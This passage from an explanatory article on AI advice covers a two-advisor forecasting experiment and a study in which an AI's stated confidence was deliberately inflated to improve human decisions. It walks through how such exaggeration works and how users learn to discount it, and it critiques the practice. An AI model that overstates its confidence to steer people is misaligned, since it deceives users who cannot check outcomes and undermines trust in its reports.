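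Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment with 69 people, who gave some weight to each advisor and about a third to their own first guess. Adjusting one advisor's report to offset the other's error reduced the average error in people's final forecasts but did not eliminate it. When people had to take an extra step to get the personal AI's advice, some didn't try and others tried and failed, so a real advisor would find it hard to predict who had a second opinion.

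A second advisor is most useful when the user can see both advisors' unadjusted reports and the two advisors have independent evidence. Products built on the same model may not have independent evidence.

### When overstated confidence helps

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that people sometimes made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. The team used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people would respond to advice, then adjusted the AI's stated confidence to improve people's final answers. This worked in four tasks involving images, text and tables, with hundreds of participants.

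Exaggeration can help when people give good advice too little weight. Suppose a user thinks an event is 50% likely and always moves halfway towards the advisor's figure. If the advisor's estimate is 70% and the user ought to adopt it, an honest report will move the user only to 60%, while a report of 90% will move them to 70%. But someone who takes the advice at face value would end up at 90%, so the method depends on knowing how each user responds.

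The gain from exaggerating also depends on users not noticing. Over many consultations, users who see the outcomes can learn that events the advisor rates at 90% happen only 70% of the time. If they respond by moving only a quarter of the way from 50% towards its figures, a report of 90% brings them back to 60%, and the advisor gains nothing. An honest report of 70% would now move them only to 55%, so the advisor would be worse off returning to honesty.

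Users who never see outcomes won't correct for an advisor's exaggeration, so its benefits could last longer. But these users are the least able to tell whether the advisor is exaggerating for their benefit or its own. A developer who finds that people undervalue good advice can keep the stated probability honest and, for instance, give sceptical users the reasons behind it or show them how often similar reports have proved right.
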